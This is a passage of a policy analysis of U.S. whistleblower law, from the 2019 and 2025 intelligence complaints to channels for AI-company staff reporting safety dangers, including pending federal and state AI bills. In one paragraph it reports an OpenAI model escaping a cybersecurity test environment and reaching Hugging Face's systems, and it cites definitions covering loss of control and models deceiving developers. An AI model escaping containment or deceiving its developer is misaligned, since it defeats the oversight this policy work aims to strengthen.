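Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House committee, challenged this in a letter to Gabbard on February 24 (Sen. Mark Warner's office, *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint*, 2026). They called a claim of privilege over this type of report "unprecedented" and asked whether Trump had made it, when and on what basis, or who had made it if he had not. Press reports had identified the person discussed in the call as Jared Kushner, the president's son-in-law.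 Warner and Himes could not confirm that from the redacted copy, but they argued that privilege could not apply to Kushner because he was not a senior official.

Their stronger argument is that an intercepted call between two foreigners is neither a presidential communication nor advice to a president. In 2019 the executive branch could at least point to a conversation in which the president had taken part. Notes of what Gabbard told Wiles about the call, however, might fall into one of those categories.

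Warner and Himes also wrote that the statute "clearly" obliges a DNI to give security direction even when the ICIG does not find a complaint credible. The text only implies this duty, by requiring the employee to obtain and follow the direction. The inference is safe, because otherwise a DNI could block the direct path to Congress by doing nothing.

### How the case differs from 2019

Joseph Maguire, the acting DNI in 2019, withheld a complaint that the ICIG had found urgent and credible. The 2025 complaint about Director Gabbard stopped one step later, in the process meant for complaints that an inspector general does not find credible.

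| | Ukraine complaint, 2019 | Complaint about Gabbard, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ICIG's finding | Urgent and credible | Urgent if true; one allegation not credible, the other undecided |
| What the complainant needed from the DNI | Delivery to the committees within seven days | Security direction, with no deadline |
| Reasons the executive branch gave | OLC's opinion and possible executive privilege | Classification, legal review, staff changes and a shutdown |
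| How the committees learned of it | From the ICIG, a week after the deadline | From the complainant's lawyer in November, according to NBC |
| Time from filing to Congress | 44 days | More than eight months |
| What Congress received | The complaint, which the House committee published | A redacted copy for the Gang of Eight to read and return |

The amendments Congress made between the two cases did not help, because Gabbard never tried to overrule the inspector general on what counts as an urgent concern.

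The ICIG's office also handled the two complaints differently. Michael Atkinson told the committees within a week of the missed deadline that a complaint existed. If NBC's sources are right, his successors asked the DNI's office for direction every month but did not tell the committees that they were getting no answer. The complainant could have disclosed the filing from the start, under the 2014 clause that lets employees tell the committees when and with whom they filed. Bakaj's November letter did much the same, and the complaint began to progress soon afterwards.

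### Section 306 of the Senate bill

In May 2026, the Senate Intelligence Committee proposed a remedy in section 306 of its *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). An employee would still have to obtain and follow the DNI's security direction "unless the Director does not provide such direction" within seven calendar days of the employee's statement. In that case, the employee could go to the committees without it. The section would make the same change for CIA staff and the CIA's director.

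If the bill had been law in 2025, the complainant could have approached the committees from June 14, assuming that the seven days run from the day the employee gives the statement to the inspector general. But the employee provides the statement to the DNI "through" the inspector general, and Gabbard said that she never had the complaint in her possession. A DNI in her position might argue that the seven days begin only when the statement reaches the DNI. The bill counts from the date on which the employee "furnishes" the statement, which favours the earlier start, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding a few words.

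In August, the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) described the section differently, saying that inspectors general must provide the direction within seven days. The bill leaves that job to the DNI or the CIA's director. It also frees the employee if that official fails to provide the direction, which the report's explanation omits. A court or an agency lawyer would follow the bill's text, but the mismatch could cause trouble for an employee who relied on the report and waited for the inspector general to act.

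Section 306 has a larger gap, because it amends the statutes for the ICIG and the CIA but not section 416 of Title 5, which governs complaints to the Defense Department's inspector general and most other inspectors general. An NSA engineer whose complaint failed the credibility test would wait at most a week for direction if she had filed with the ICIG, but could still wait indefinitely if she had filed with the Defense Department's inspector general.

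The bill also does not address a DNI who answers on the sixth day with unworkable instructions. It would revive the constitutional dispute of the 1990s, because an employee could give Congress classified information without approval from anyone in the executive branch. A president who signed the bill could attach the same reservation Clinton did in 1998.

Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, welcomed the section as a fix for a problem he had "long sought to address", but objected that employees would still have to send details of their complaints to the directors first, which some avoid for fear of retaliation. He offered an amendment to add whistleblower protections that the committee had approved in earlier years. It failed 8 to 9, with all Republicans against it and all Democrats and the independent Angus King in favour. The committee then approved the whole bill 14 to 3.

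Section 306 is not law. The House committee approved its own intelligence bill in July (Vance (2026), in *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*), and Congress had enacted neither bill by November 23. The previous year's intelligence bill passed as part of the annual defence bill, so this year's may too. The new defence bill was still before Congress in October, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent the armed services committees its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Any bill not passed by the time this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

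### The release of Atkinson's files

Gabbard reopened the 2019 complaint while the one about her was still in dispute. The House committee voted on March 24, 2026, to release two transcripts of Atkinson's closed testimony. On April 13 Gabbard published them with records from Atkinson's review and accused him and the Ukraine complainant of helping to "manufacture a conspiracy" against Trump.

The most damaging new fact in the transcripts is that the complainant did not mention having had contact with Democratic staff of the House committee before filing when Atkinson's investigators asked who else knew about the disclosure. The New York Times had reported the contact in October 2019. The complainant called Atkinson's office to admit it only after the press reported it. An employee may lawfully talk to committee staff, but the omission deprived Atkinson of information he needed when he assessed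 the complainant's motives.

According to the files, the complainant was a registered Democrat who had worked closely with Joe Biden and travelled to Ukraine with him. Atkinson had told Maguire about signs of bias, but later testified that he had never considered the complainant politically biased. A reader of the files could reasonably disagree. The colleague who supported the complaint also had doubts, saying that they themselves could not have got from "point A to Z" as the complainant did. Atkinson had also contacted the inspectors general of the State, Justice and Defense departments to see whether they could continue if someone stopped him. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence presented this as evidence of misconduct, but it could equally have been a precaution by an official who expected obstruction.

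None of this disproves the central allegation, which the White House's own record of the call supports. Gabbard's office also wrote, incorrectly, that after his review Atkinson ignored the Justice Department's opinion and sent the complaint to Congress. He told the committees only that the complaint existed, and Maguire delivered it.

### The criminal referrals

On April 15 Gabbard's office confirmed that it had asked the Justice Department to consider criminal charges against "one or more former employees of the intelligence community". An intelligence official told Fox News that the request was aimed at Atkinson and the complainant (Washington Examiner, *ODNI files criminal referrals for ex-inspector general and whistleblower*, 2026). Gabbard's general counsel wrote of "possible criminal activity" connected with Atkinson's two briefings to the House committee (quoted in Fox News, *ODNI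 sends criminal referrals to DOJ for ex-IG, whistleblower*). When asked which laws might have been broken, Gabbard said she was leaving that to the Justice Department's lawyers (Cohen, Perez and Lyngaas, *DNI Tulsi Gabbard sends criminal referral over Trump’s 2019 impeachment*).

Prosecutors must charge most federal crimes within five years, so the deadline for charging a misleading answer given in August 2019 would normally have passed in August 2024. They could try to charge older conduct by alleging a conspiracy that continued into recent years, but they would have to prove the conspiracy.

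Himes predicted that the referral would "amount to nothing" in court but would discourage other employees from approaching Congress, which he suspected was its purpose. Sen. Mark Warner described it as apparent retaliation "for whistleblowing itself" (*Warner Statement on Gabbard’s Criminal Referral of Lawful Whistleblower*, 2026). Gabbard's office maintained that it was exposing an abuse of the whistleblower process and that this would help prevent another.

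Warner called this the kind of reprisal the law exists to prevent, but the law offers little help against it. The protections Congress passed in 2014 cover personnel decisions and security clearances, but not criminal referrals. The ICIG's statute bans reprisal in broader terms but gives a complainant no right to sue. The Senate's bill for 2027 would require an agency's general counsel to notify the intelligence committees of any criminal referral of a current or former intelligence employee. That would let Congress object sooner, but it would not stop the referral.

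No charges over the 2019 complaint have become public. The Justice Department has a wider criminal investigation, based in Florida, into whether earlier inquiries violated Trump's rights. In September, *Ex-White House election official leaves DOJ probe of Trump foes, sources say* (Goudsward, 2026) reported that a second lawyer had resigned from the investigation. The public record does not show whether it covers Atkinson or the complainant.

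Jay Clayton has succeeded Gabbard as DNI and taken over the office's unresolved matters with the committees. When Democrats take the committee chairs in January 2027, they will be able to subpoena the complaint about Gabbard and the intelligence report behind it, as Adam Schiff did with the Ukraine complaint.

### Removals of inspectors general

Trump has dismissed nearly 20 inspectors general since returning to office in January 2025, according to *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026). His administration also put a hold on funding for the inspectors general's council. Most of the dismissals came on a single night that January, without the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons the law requires. They included Robert Storch of the Defense Department, whose office handles urgent concerns from the NSA and the other large defence agencies. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that Trump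 had broken the law but declined to reinstate the inspectors general who had sued.

The effect of these events on complaints is difficult to measure. The Intelligence Community Inspector General (2026) counted 1,177 new contacts and opened 318 complaints in the six months to March 2026, so employees have not stopped approaching that office. Its counts of urgent concern complaints are too small and too inconsistent over the years to show an effect. No count can include employees who decided to keep quiet because of the dismissals or the referral of Atkinson.

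Fox's letter is more direct evidence that the choice of inspector general matters. He had worked for Gabbard before the Senate confirmed him as ICIG, and he would probably have rejected the complaint about her, which Johnson accepted, as not urgent. Nobody else in the executive branch could have overruled him. Under his office's current procedure, the complainant would also have had no direct path to Congress, and so no basis for requesting direction on how to contact it securely.

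## 2024 to 2026: what staff of AI developers can already report, and to whom

The 1998 Act already covers some people who work with AI. An analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA) who uses a language model to sort intercepts can report an urgent concern like any other analyst there. It is less clear what the Act offers people at private AI companies, since most of them have no connection with an intelligence agency.

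### Who in AI work the 1998 Act covers

Eligibility depends mainly on the employer. Under section 416 in the U.S. Code, the ICIG can take complaints from employees of intelligence agencies, people on loan to those agencies, and any "employee of a contractor to the intelligence community". The section does not require a contractor's employee to work on the contract or hold a clearance. If a developer sells the CIA a document-search tool, a researcher at the company who only tests its consumer chatbot is eligible on a literal reading. An ICIG could still decide that Congress meant only people who do intelligence work, and the Act's bar on judicial review would make that decision hard to challenge.

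The contract must be with an intelligence agency. In July 2025 the Defense Department's AI office awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That office is not one of the 18 bodies in the intelligence community, so those awards alone would not make the companies' staff eligible. Agencies can also buy access to a model through a cloud provider, which may then be the only contractor. Section 416 does not mention subcontractors, although Congress included them when it banned reprisal against contractors' staff in 2018.

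Government employees who test commercial models have different reporting options if they work outside the intelligence community. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates developers' models, is part of the Commerce Department, so its staff can use the 1998 procedure only while on loan to an intelligence agency. Otherwise, the general whistleblower law lets them take classified evidence to their department's inspector general.

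More people at AI companies may soon handle intelligence without working for a contractor. The Senate Intelligence Committee's bill for 2027 would have the NSA run a three-year pilot programme to share threat intelligence with frontier developers, and offer outside researchers a facility for testing models before release. Neither arrangement would necessarily involve a contract.

### Whether a commercial model is part of an intelligence activity

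An eligible employee's complaint must still fit the definition of an urgent concern. A complaint about a dangerous commercial model usually won't, because it has nothing to do with an intelligence activity, even though such a model can easily be a matter of national security.

Suppose the NSA uses a developer's model to summarise intercepted messages, and an engineer at the company discovers that an update makes the model invent passages and that managers have hidden this from the agency. The engineer could report this because it is a serious problem in the NSA's own work. If the engineer instead finds that the public version gives useful advice on making a nerve agent, the danger may be greater, but no intelligence activity has gone wrong. To report a theft of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, the engineer would have to explain how the theft endangers the NSA's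 operations, perhaps because a foreign service could study the weights and learn how to deceive the model.

False statements to Congress may be easier to report. Section 416 does not specify who must have made the statement, so it could cover a company executive who misleads a committee about how well a model performs in an intelligence programme. The Senate bill would also require the DNI to tell the intelligence committees about novel uses of AI before the agencies adopt them. An employee who knew that the DNI had deliberately failed to disclose one could report it as a wilful withholding.

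### The NSA's request to pause cryptography research

In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

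The next day, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the Trump administration had asked the developers to pause this work, partly because officials feared that China might steal it. VandeHei was unsure whether all of them had agreed. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused at the NSA's request. Reuters also reported, in a story The Jerusalem Post ran as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, that the agency was considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive cryptography research in the AI industry and a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

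NSA employees could use the 1998 procedure for some complaints about this. An employee could report a false statement if an official told the intelligence committees that the companies had volunteered to pause when the NSA had threatened them. An employee could also report that the agency was using one of the weaknesses to read Americans' messages without a court order. A mathematician who thinks the pause will help China overtake American researchers could not use the procedure, because that is a difference of opinion about policy.

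A complaint that the NSA lacks legal authority to restrain the companies is less certain. VandeHei wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. If the companies agreed freely, the NSA may have broken no law by asking. If it used threats, an employee could allege a violation of law, but the agency might reply that vetting commercial products is not an intelligence activity. It would then have to explain what other authority it was using.

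The complaint might also have to pass through people involved in the dispute. According to VandeHei, the DNI, Jay Clayton, leads the president's task force on AI. He would also receive any complaint filed with the ICIG. A complaint filed with the Defense Department's inspector general would go to the NSA's director instead, but would still reach Clayton if the NSA's director declared a conflict of interest.

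Staff at the AI companies have much less access to the procedure. They are ineligible if their employer has no contract with an intelligence agency. If it has one, they could report what the NSA did, but probably not what their own company did. For example, if a developer told the NSA that it had stopped the research but secretly continued, its staff probably could not use the procedure to report it. The company lied to the NSA rather than to Congress, and the research is not a federal intelligence activity unless the company is doing it for an agency.

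A clearance requirement could leave some researchers worse off. If the government granted clearances without contracts, these researchers would take on the legal duties that come with secrets but would not become employees of an intelligence contractor. They could then hold classified evidence and have no right to make an inspector general send it to Congress.

They would still have one protection, because the 2024 rule on disclosing secrets to an inspector general covers any "individual", not only eligible employees. A researcher who followed the security procedures could therefore lawfully show the evidence to the NSA's inspector general, who could investigate but would have no 14-day deadline.

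### The 2024 disputes over non-disclosure agreements

Most AI safety reports will involve no classified information, and the first obstacle to making them has been the employment contract. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, even though this put vested shares worth nearly $2 million at risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that OpenAI backed down after press coverage and that the law offered him little protection.

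In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to promise an anonymous way to report risks to the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation, and to protect employees who went public after other channels had failed. These promises would be voluntary, so a company could later withdraw them.

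Employees did have one federal reporting channel that a contract could not block. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, forbids anyone to impede reports to it of possible securities violations, including through confidentiality agreements. In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the commission that OpenAI's agreements impeded such reports. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, also wrote to OpenAI's chief executive that year about the allegedly illegal restrictions, according to his office. But the commission can act only on violations of securities law, so an employee could report that a developer had misled investors about a model's safety, but not that the model was dangerous.

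A ban on restrictive contracts does not stop a company from firing someone. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. The company said the firing was unrelated and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell from these facts who is right, so the remedy and the burden of proof matter as much as the right to speak.

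### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Grassley and five other senators, two Republicans and three Democrats, proposed a federal remedy in May 2025, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". A security vulnerability is a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology. A violation is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

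Sayidali and her co-authors praise the bill for protecting people who disclose dangers that are not illegal. That protection is the bill's main advance, but the wording is narrower than they describe, because the employee must reasonably believe that someone has failed to respond properly to the danger. An engineer who reports a serious danger on the day she finds it, before managers have had time to act, might not meet that test.

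Under the bill, employees could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general, any member or committee of Congress, or someone at the company with authority to deal with the problem. It would not protect disclosures to the press. An employee who suffered reprisal could complain to the Labor Department and, if the department had not decided within 180 days, sue in federal court and have a jury trial. The remedies would include reinstatement, double back pay and legal costs, and no contract could waive them or force the employee into arbitration.

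The burden of proof favours employees. The bill adopts the procedure for aviation whistleblowers, under which an employer must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. That procedure also gives employees only 90 days to file with the Labor Department. The bill's six-year limit applies to the later lawsuit, so an employee who relied on it could miss the 90-day deadline and lose the case.

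AIWI, which works on protection for AI whistleblowers, found gaps in the bill for outside evaluators and for people who report violations of state AI law. The gap for evaluators exists because the bill defines an employer as someone who pays the individual for work. If a developer hires a testing firm, the bill protects the firm's employee from retaliation by the firm, but the developer could still end the firm's contract because of what she reported.

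The bill is not law. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote in support to the chairman of the Senate committee responsible for it. PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* shows that the bill was still with that committee in July 2026. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which had a better chance of reaching a vote.

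### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main state law written for staff of frontier developers. It protects employees who tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", or about a breach of SB 53. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Companies cannot use contracts to prevent these reports, and large developers must give staff an anonymous internal channel.

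SB 53's whistleblower protection applies only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes this narrow eligibility to late amendments. The law's employee provisions would not cover an engineer who trains models but has no safety duties, even if she discovered a catastrophic danger. She could still report a critical safety incident through the mechanism SB 53 opens to the public, and California's general whistleblower law would protect her if she reported a violation of law.

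New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 mainly impose duties on developers, such as reporting incidents and undergoing audits. Employees in both states have broader protection under general employment law. New York protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the employer has broken no law, and Congress is one of the bodies they may report to. Sayidali and her co-authors treat New York as the exception among the states, but Illinois added similar wording to its general whistleblower law in 2025. These laws protect people based on where they work, and many AI researchers work in California.

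### Federal contractors and the 2026 AI bills

Many AI companies sell to the federal government outside the intelligence agencies, and two existing laws may protect their staff from reprisal. One covers employees of contractors and subcontractors for the Defense Department and NASA, and the other covers those for civilian agencies. Both protect reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, among other subjects. The text does not expressly require the danger to come from the contract, but an inspector general might still expect some connection. An employee can report to an inspector general, a member of Congress or a responsible manager, among others, and can eventually sue over reprisal.

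These laws do not cover contractors' disclosures about intelligence agencies' activities, which fall under the 1998 Act and the 2018 ban on reprisal instead. The House passed a bill to strengthen protections for contractors' staff in July 2026 (House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Robert Garcia and Chairman James Comer Pass Bipartisan Bill* (2026)).

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, included employee protections in a June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act, a much broader bill (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). The sponsors aimed to make leading state rules against retaliation a national standard, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Trahan's office.

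In July they introduced the frontier-model part of that plan as the FRONTIER Act. None of the nine sections described in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office covers whistleblowers. The bill would require developers to report critical safety incidents to a new Commerce Department official, and would require the largest developers to give licensed outside verifiers access to unredacted records. An employee who knew that the company had hidden an incident would have to rely on another law for protection. The bill was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*.

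The bill could also weaken SB 53 indirectly. It would stop states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting requirements on developers concerning catastrophic risk, but would not affect generally applicable laws. The summary does not list employee protection among the blocked subjects, so California's ban on retaliation might survive. But if California could no longer enforce its transparency requirements for developers, employees would have fewer violations of SB 53 to report.

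| Law | Who can report | What they can report | To whom | Remedy for reprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 Act | Staff of intelligence agencies and their contractors | Urgent concerns | An inspector general, then the intelligence committees | None in the Act; executive branch review under other laws |
| Federal contractor laws | Staff of other federal contractors and subcontractors | Danger to public health or safety; waste or lawbreaking on a contract | Inspectors general, members of Congress, managers and others | Agency order, then federal court |
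| California SB 53 | Employees with safety duties at frontier developers | Danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers | State court, including legal fees |
| New York and Illinois general laws | Employees in any industry | Lawbreaking; danger to public health or safety | Government bodies, supervisors | State court, including reinstatement and back pay |
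| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not enacted) | Employees and independent contractors in AI work | Security lapses; federal violations; failure to respond to a danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers | Labor Department, then federal court |

In July 2026, an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity test escaped its test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and her co-authors find it unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government body. SB 53 would have protected the employee only if they had a safety role and reasonable cause to believe that the danger came from a catastrophic risk. The contractor laws and the New York law cover dangers to public health or safety, which may not include an intrusion into one company's computers.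 The federal bill would have helped most because it also covers dangers to national security, provided the employee reasonably believed that OpenAI was not responding properly.

### When the evidence is secret or dangerous to send

Of these laws, only the 1998 Act provides a procedure for moving classified evidence to Congress. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect a "lawful act" of providing information and has no clause on classified material. An employee who gave a classified report to a member of Congress without authorisation could lose the bill's protection, because the executive branch would call the disclosure unlawful. California's attorney general has no general right to see federal secrets. In either case, it would be safer to take the classified part to a federal inspector general who can lawfully receive it and keep it out of the other complaint.

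Trade secrets are easier to disclose lawfully. Since 2016, federal law has given people immunity if they reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This immunity does not clearly cover reports of dangers that are legal. SB 53 helps by making some safety failures illegal, including materially false statements by frontier developers about catastrophic risk, so an employee who can show that a published safety report is false has a violation to report. California also exempts these employee reports from its public records law.

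Evidence can be dangerous to send even when the sender has immunity. A copy of a model's weights on an employee's laptop could let a thief take the model, which is the kind of security lapse the federal bill would let people report. A model's instructions for making a pathogen would be dangerous in an ordinary email to a congressional office, as would the unpublished methods behind the cryptographic findings. None of the AI-specific laws and bills described here sets up a secure way to deliver such evidence, or a rule on how much of it to include.

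The employee can usually describe the dangerous part without removing it, as under the 1998 procedure, but the recipient must then get the evidence from the company. The California attorney general can subpoena it, but an individual member of Congress cannot, and the Labor Department would investigate the reprisal, not the model.

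## Whether a route of this kind could carry AI safety reports

Congress could build a similar route for AI safety reports, and the constitutional objection would be weaker than it was in 1998. But Congress would have to create several parts of that route. The AI laws and bills mostly cover whether employees may speak and what they can do about reprisal. They don't specify who must examine the evidence, how soon, or who in Congress will hear the result.

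### Trade secrets and the president's claim

The 1998 Act sends complaints through an agency head largely because presidents claim control over classified information.

A company has no comparable claim. Trade-secret law protects a business against competitors, thieves and disloyal staff. Congress wrote the federal version and can add exceptions, as it did for some whistleblowers in 2016. Courts have also been unsympathetic to companies that try to keep secrets from Congress. In Ashland Oil v. FTC (1976), a federal appeals court let the Federal Trade Commission give a House subcommittee an oil company's confidential data on its gas reserves over the company's objection.

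Companies have constitutional rights against unreasonable searches and against the taking of their property. Those rights limit how officials collect evidence and what they do with it, but they do not let a company decide whether Congress may hear about a danger. Presidents have claimed that kind of power over classified information.

Some AI evidence will still be classified. An engineer may be working on a model for the NSA, or on cryptographic findings that the agency wants to control. The Atomic Energy Act also treats data on the design of nuclear weapons as secret, whoever produced it, so testing what a model can describe about warheads could create secret material on a private company's servers. The president's claim becomes relevant again in these cases.

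For everything else, a gatekeeper would need another justification. One is technical screening, because a specialist could tell whether a frightening test score reflects a real danger or a badly designed test, which a committee aide may not be able to do. Another is protecting dangerous material, such as a model's weights.

Both are good reasons to have a specialist receive the complaint, but neither requires giving the specialist the power to stop it. A screener who thinks a complaint is weak can attach an opinion and send it on. Dangerous material can stay in a secure room while the committee learns that a complaint exists and roughly what it alleges. A screener for AI safety reports could therefore decide how the evidence is handled, but not whether Congress learns of the complaint. Copying the 1998 Act literally would give the developer's chief executive the agency head's role, which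 has little benefit beyond letting the executive comment.

### What each part would need

Under the 1998 Act, who may complain depends on who employs them. For AI, the natural group to cover is everyone with authorised access to a developer's unreleased models or internal safety records. That would include engineers without safety duties, whom the whistleblower provisions of California's SB 53 leave out, and outside testers, some of them unpaid. Sayidali and colleagues point out that the federal bills cover only people on a company's payroll or under contract, although a developer can cut off an unpaid tester's access for finding something inconvenient. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that wider coverage costs more, because developers may have to set up extra reporting channels for contractors and third parties. A single government channel would save them most of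 that expense.

The route also needs a counterpart to "urgent concern". The FRONTIER Act, the House bill on frontier models, offers "critical safety incident", but the term is too narrow. The bill's confidential reporting system would accept reports of such incidents, which the text on LegiScan defines as unauthorised access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of the model, or a model deceiving its developer outside a test designed to provoke deception. This definition would not cover a test showing that a model can help an amateur make a nerve agent.

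In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers how the government might safely run its own project to build human-level AI. She recommends setting the threshold for reporting a dangerous capability well below the level at which the risk becomes unacceptable, and suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. This protection would cover nearly every sincere worry about AI, including many that are really disagreements about company strategy.

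A narrower definition could cover a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, a standard several laws already use. It could also cover false statements to the government about a model's safety and the deliberate withholding of test results that the law requires a developer to disclose. The 1998 Act similarly covers lies to Congress. An inspector would often find a false statement easier to judge than a danger, because the inspector can compare the statement with the developer's records without first deciding how dangerous the model is.

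Someone must then be able to read those records. No federal official has a general power to enter an AI developer's offices after a tip and open its test logs. The FRONTIER Act would come close by giving auditors hired by large developers, and licensed verifiers who assess the very largest, access to records, staff and systems. A developer could require the auditors to work on its premises and forbid them to copy anything or take notes. An inspector general reads a secret file inside an agency under similar conditions. But the bill gives an engineer no formal way to point the auditors to a particular file.

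The bill also sets no deadlines for employees' reports. It would give a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, but it treats an engineer who submits a report as a member of the public. The new Commerce Department official "shall" review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public. The 1998 Act's limits of 14 days for a credibility determination and seven days for delivery would suit most AI complaints if the period began on the day of filing.

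An emergency needs a faster route. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, which intelligence agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president and other top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

No committee in Congress is the obvious recipient for AI safety reports. House leaders referred the FRONTIER Act to both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee, according to LegiScan. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect reports to any member or committee but would not require anyone to read them. Under the FRONTIER Act, Congress would receive an annual summary of incidents with the names removed and, according to Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, a copy of any emergency order against a model. Congress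 could instead name one committee in each chamber and give each a secure room and a few cleared staff from both parties.

The complaints of 2019 and 2025 both stalled when a DNI did not act, so a new route should let employees proceed when an official fails to respond. Section 306 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's bill would let an intelligence employee contact Congress after seven days without security direction. An AI law could be simpler where nothing is classified, because the employee needs nobody's permission and the law could allow direct contact with the committee at any time.

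Some evidence suggests that people would use that option. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) uses a random sample from lists of well-known whistleblowers. Half of the sample made their first report outside the organisation, and more than 80 per cent made their last one outside. If a law offers no next step after a failed report, some of these people will probably go to a journalist.

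Congress has made the most progress on remedies for reprisal. It can give AI staff stronger remedies than it has given intelligence officers, because a court can reinstate an AI engineer without second-guessing a security clearance decision. Grassley's bill would give AI staff a jury trial, as would the June draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft defines an "AI violation" only as a breach of federal law, but it brings in other dangers by referring to the whistleblower law for civil servants. A court would have to work out how that reference applies to a private company's staff.

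Sayidali and her co-authors want two additions. Congress could ban employers from imposing silencing agreements, as securities regulators already do, because employees often don't know that these agreements are unenforceable. It could also list cancelling an employee's shares as a form of reprisal, since shares make up much of the pay at many AI companies and employees often can't sell them without the company's help.

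Sometimes a government customer presses a company to punish an employee. On May 21, the Senate passed S. 4631, a bill to protect whistleblowers, including contractors' staff, when a federal employee orders the reprisal (U.S. Senate, *Record*, 2026). It would help an engineer at an AI company if an official at an agency that buys the company's models ordered the company to punish the engineer for reporting a fault.

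### Four designs

Congress could extend the remit of an existing inspector general. These offices have investigators, secure premises and long-standing contacts with congressional committees, and federal contractor laws already direct some AI employees to report to them. But an inspector general's job is to examine an agency. The Commerce Department's inspector general could examine whether officials had ignored a warning about a model, but would need new authority to investigate the developer. Another reason the ICIG would be a poor choice is that its complaints go to the DNI, who also leads the president's AI task force. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks that even a government AI project would need specialised internal auditors as well as the usual oversight.

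A new inspector for frontier AI would avoid the jurisdiction problem. A bill in the previous U.S. Congress would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, and the FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Beri and Baker propose an office devoted to AI whistleblowers that would take anonymous reports and pay rewards.

The proposed Under Secretary is more of a regulator than an inspector. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint this official, who would write the rules, license the verifiers and receive the incident reports. An engineer who believed the Under Secretary had overlooked a danger would have to complain to the same official. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that officials at the department's AI centre were recently asked to report informally to a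 White House office, which is already some reason to worry about independence there. An inspector would need Senate confirmation, a fixed term, separate staff and a personal duty to inform Congress.

Outside auditors could receive reports instead. In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a safety accord containing voluntary promises on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by December 31 and aim to have independent board committees review compliance by the end of January. They set no date for the auditors to finish, and none of the dated commitments mentions reports from staff.

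Auditors have technical skill and would already be working inside the company, but the company chooses and pays them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the accord's provision for independent assessments a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. Another auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that without rules, careless firms will undercut careful ones. Both work for firms that would profit from stricter standards, but they are right that a developer could shop around for a lenient auditor.

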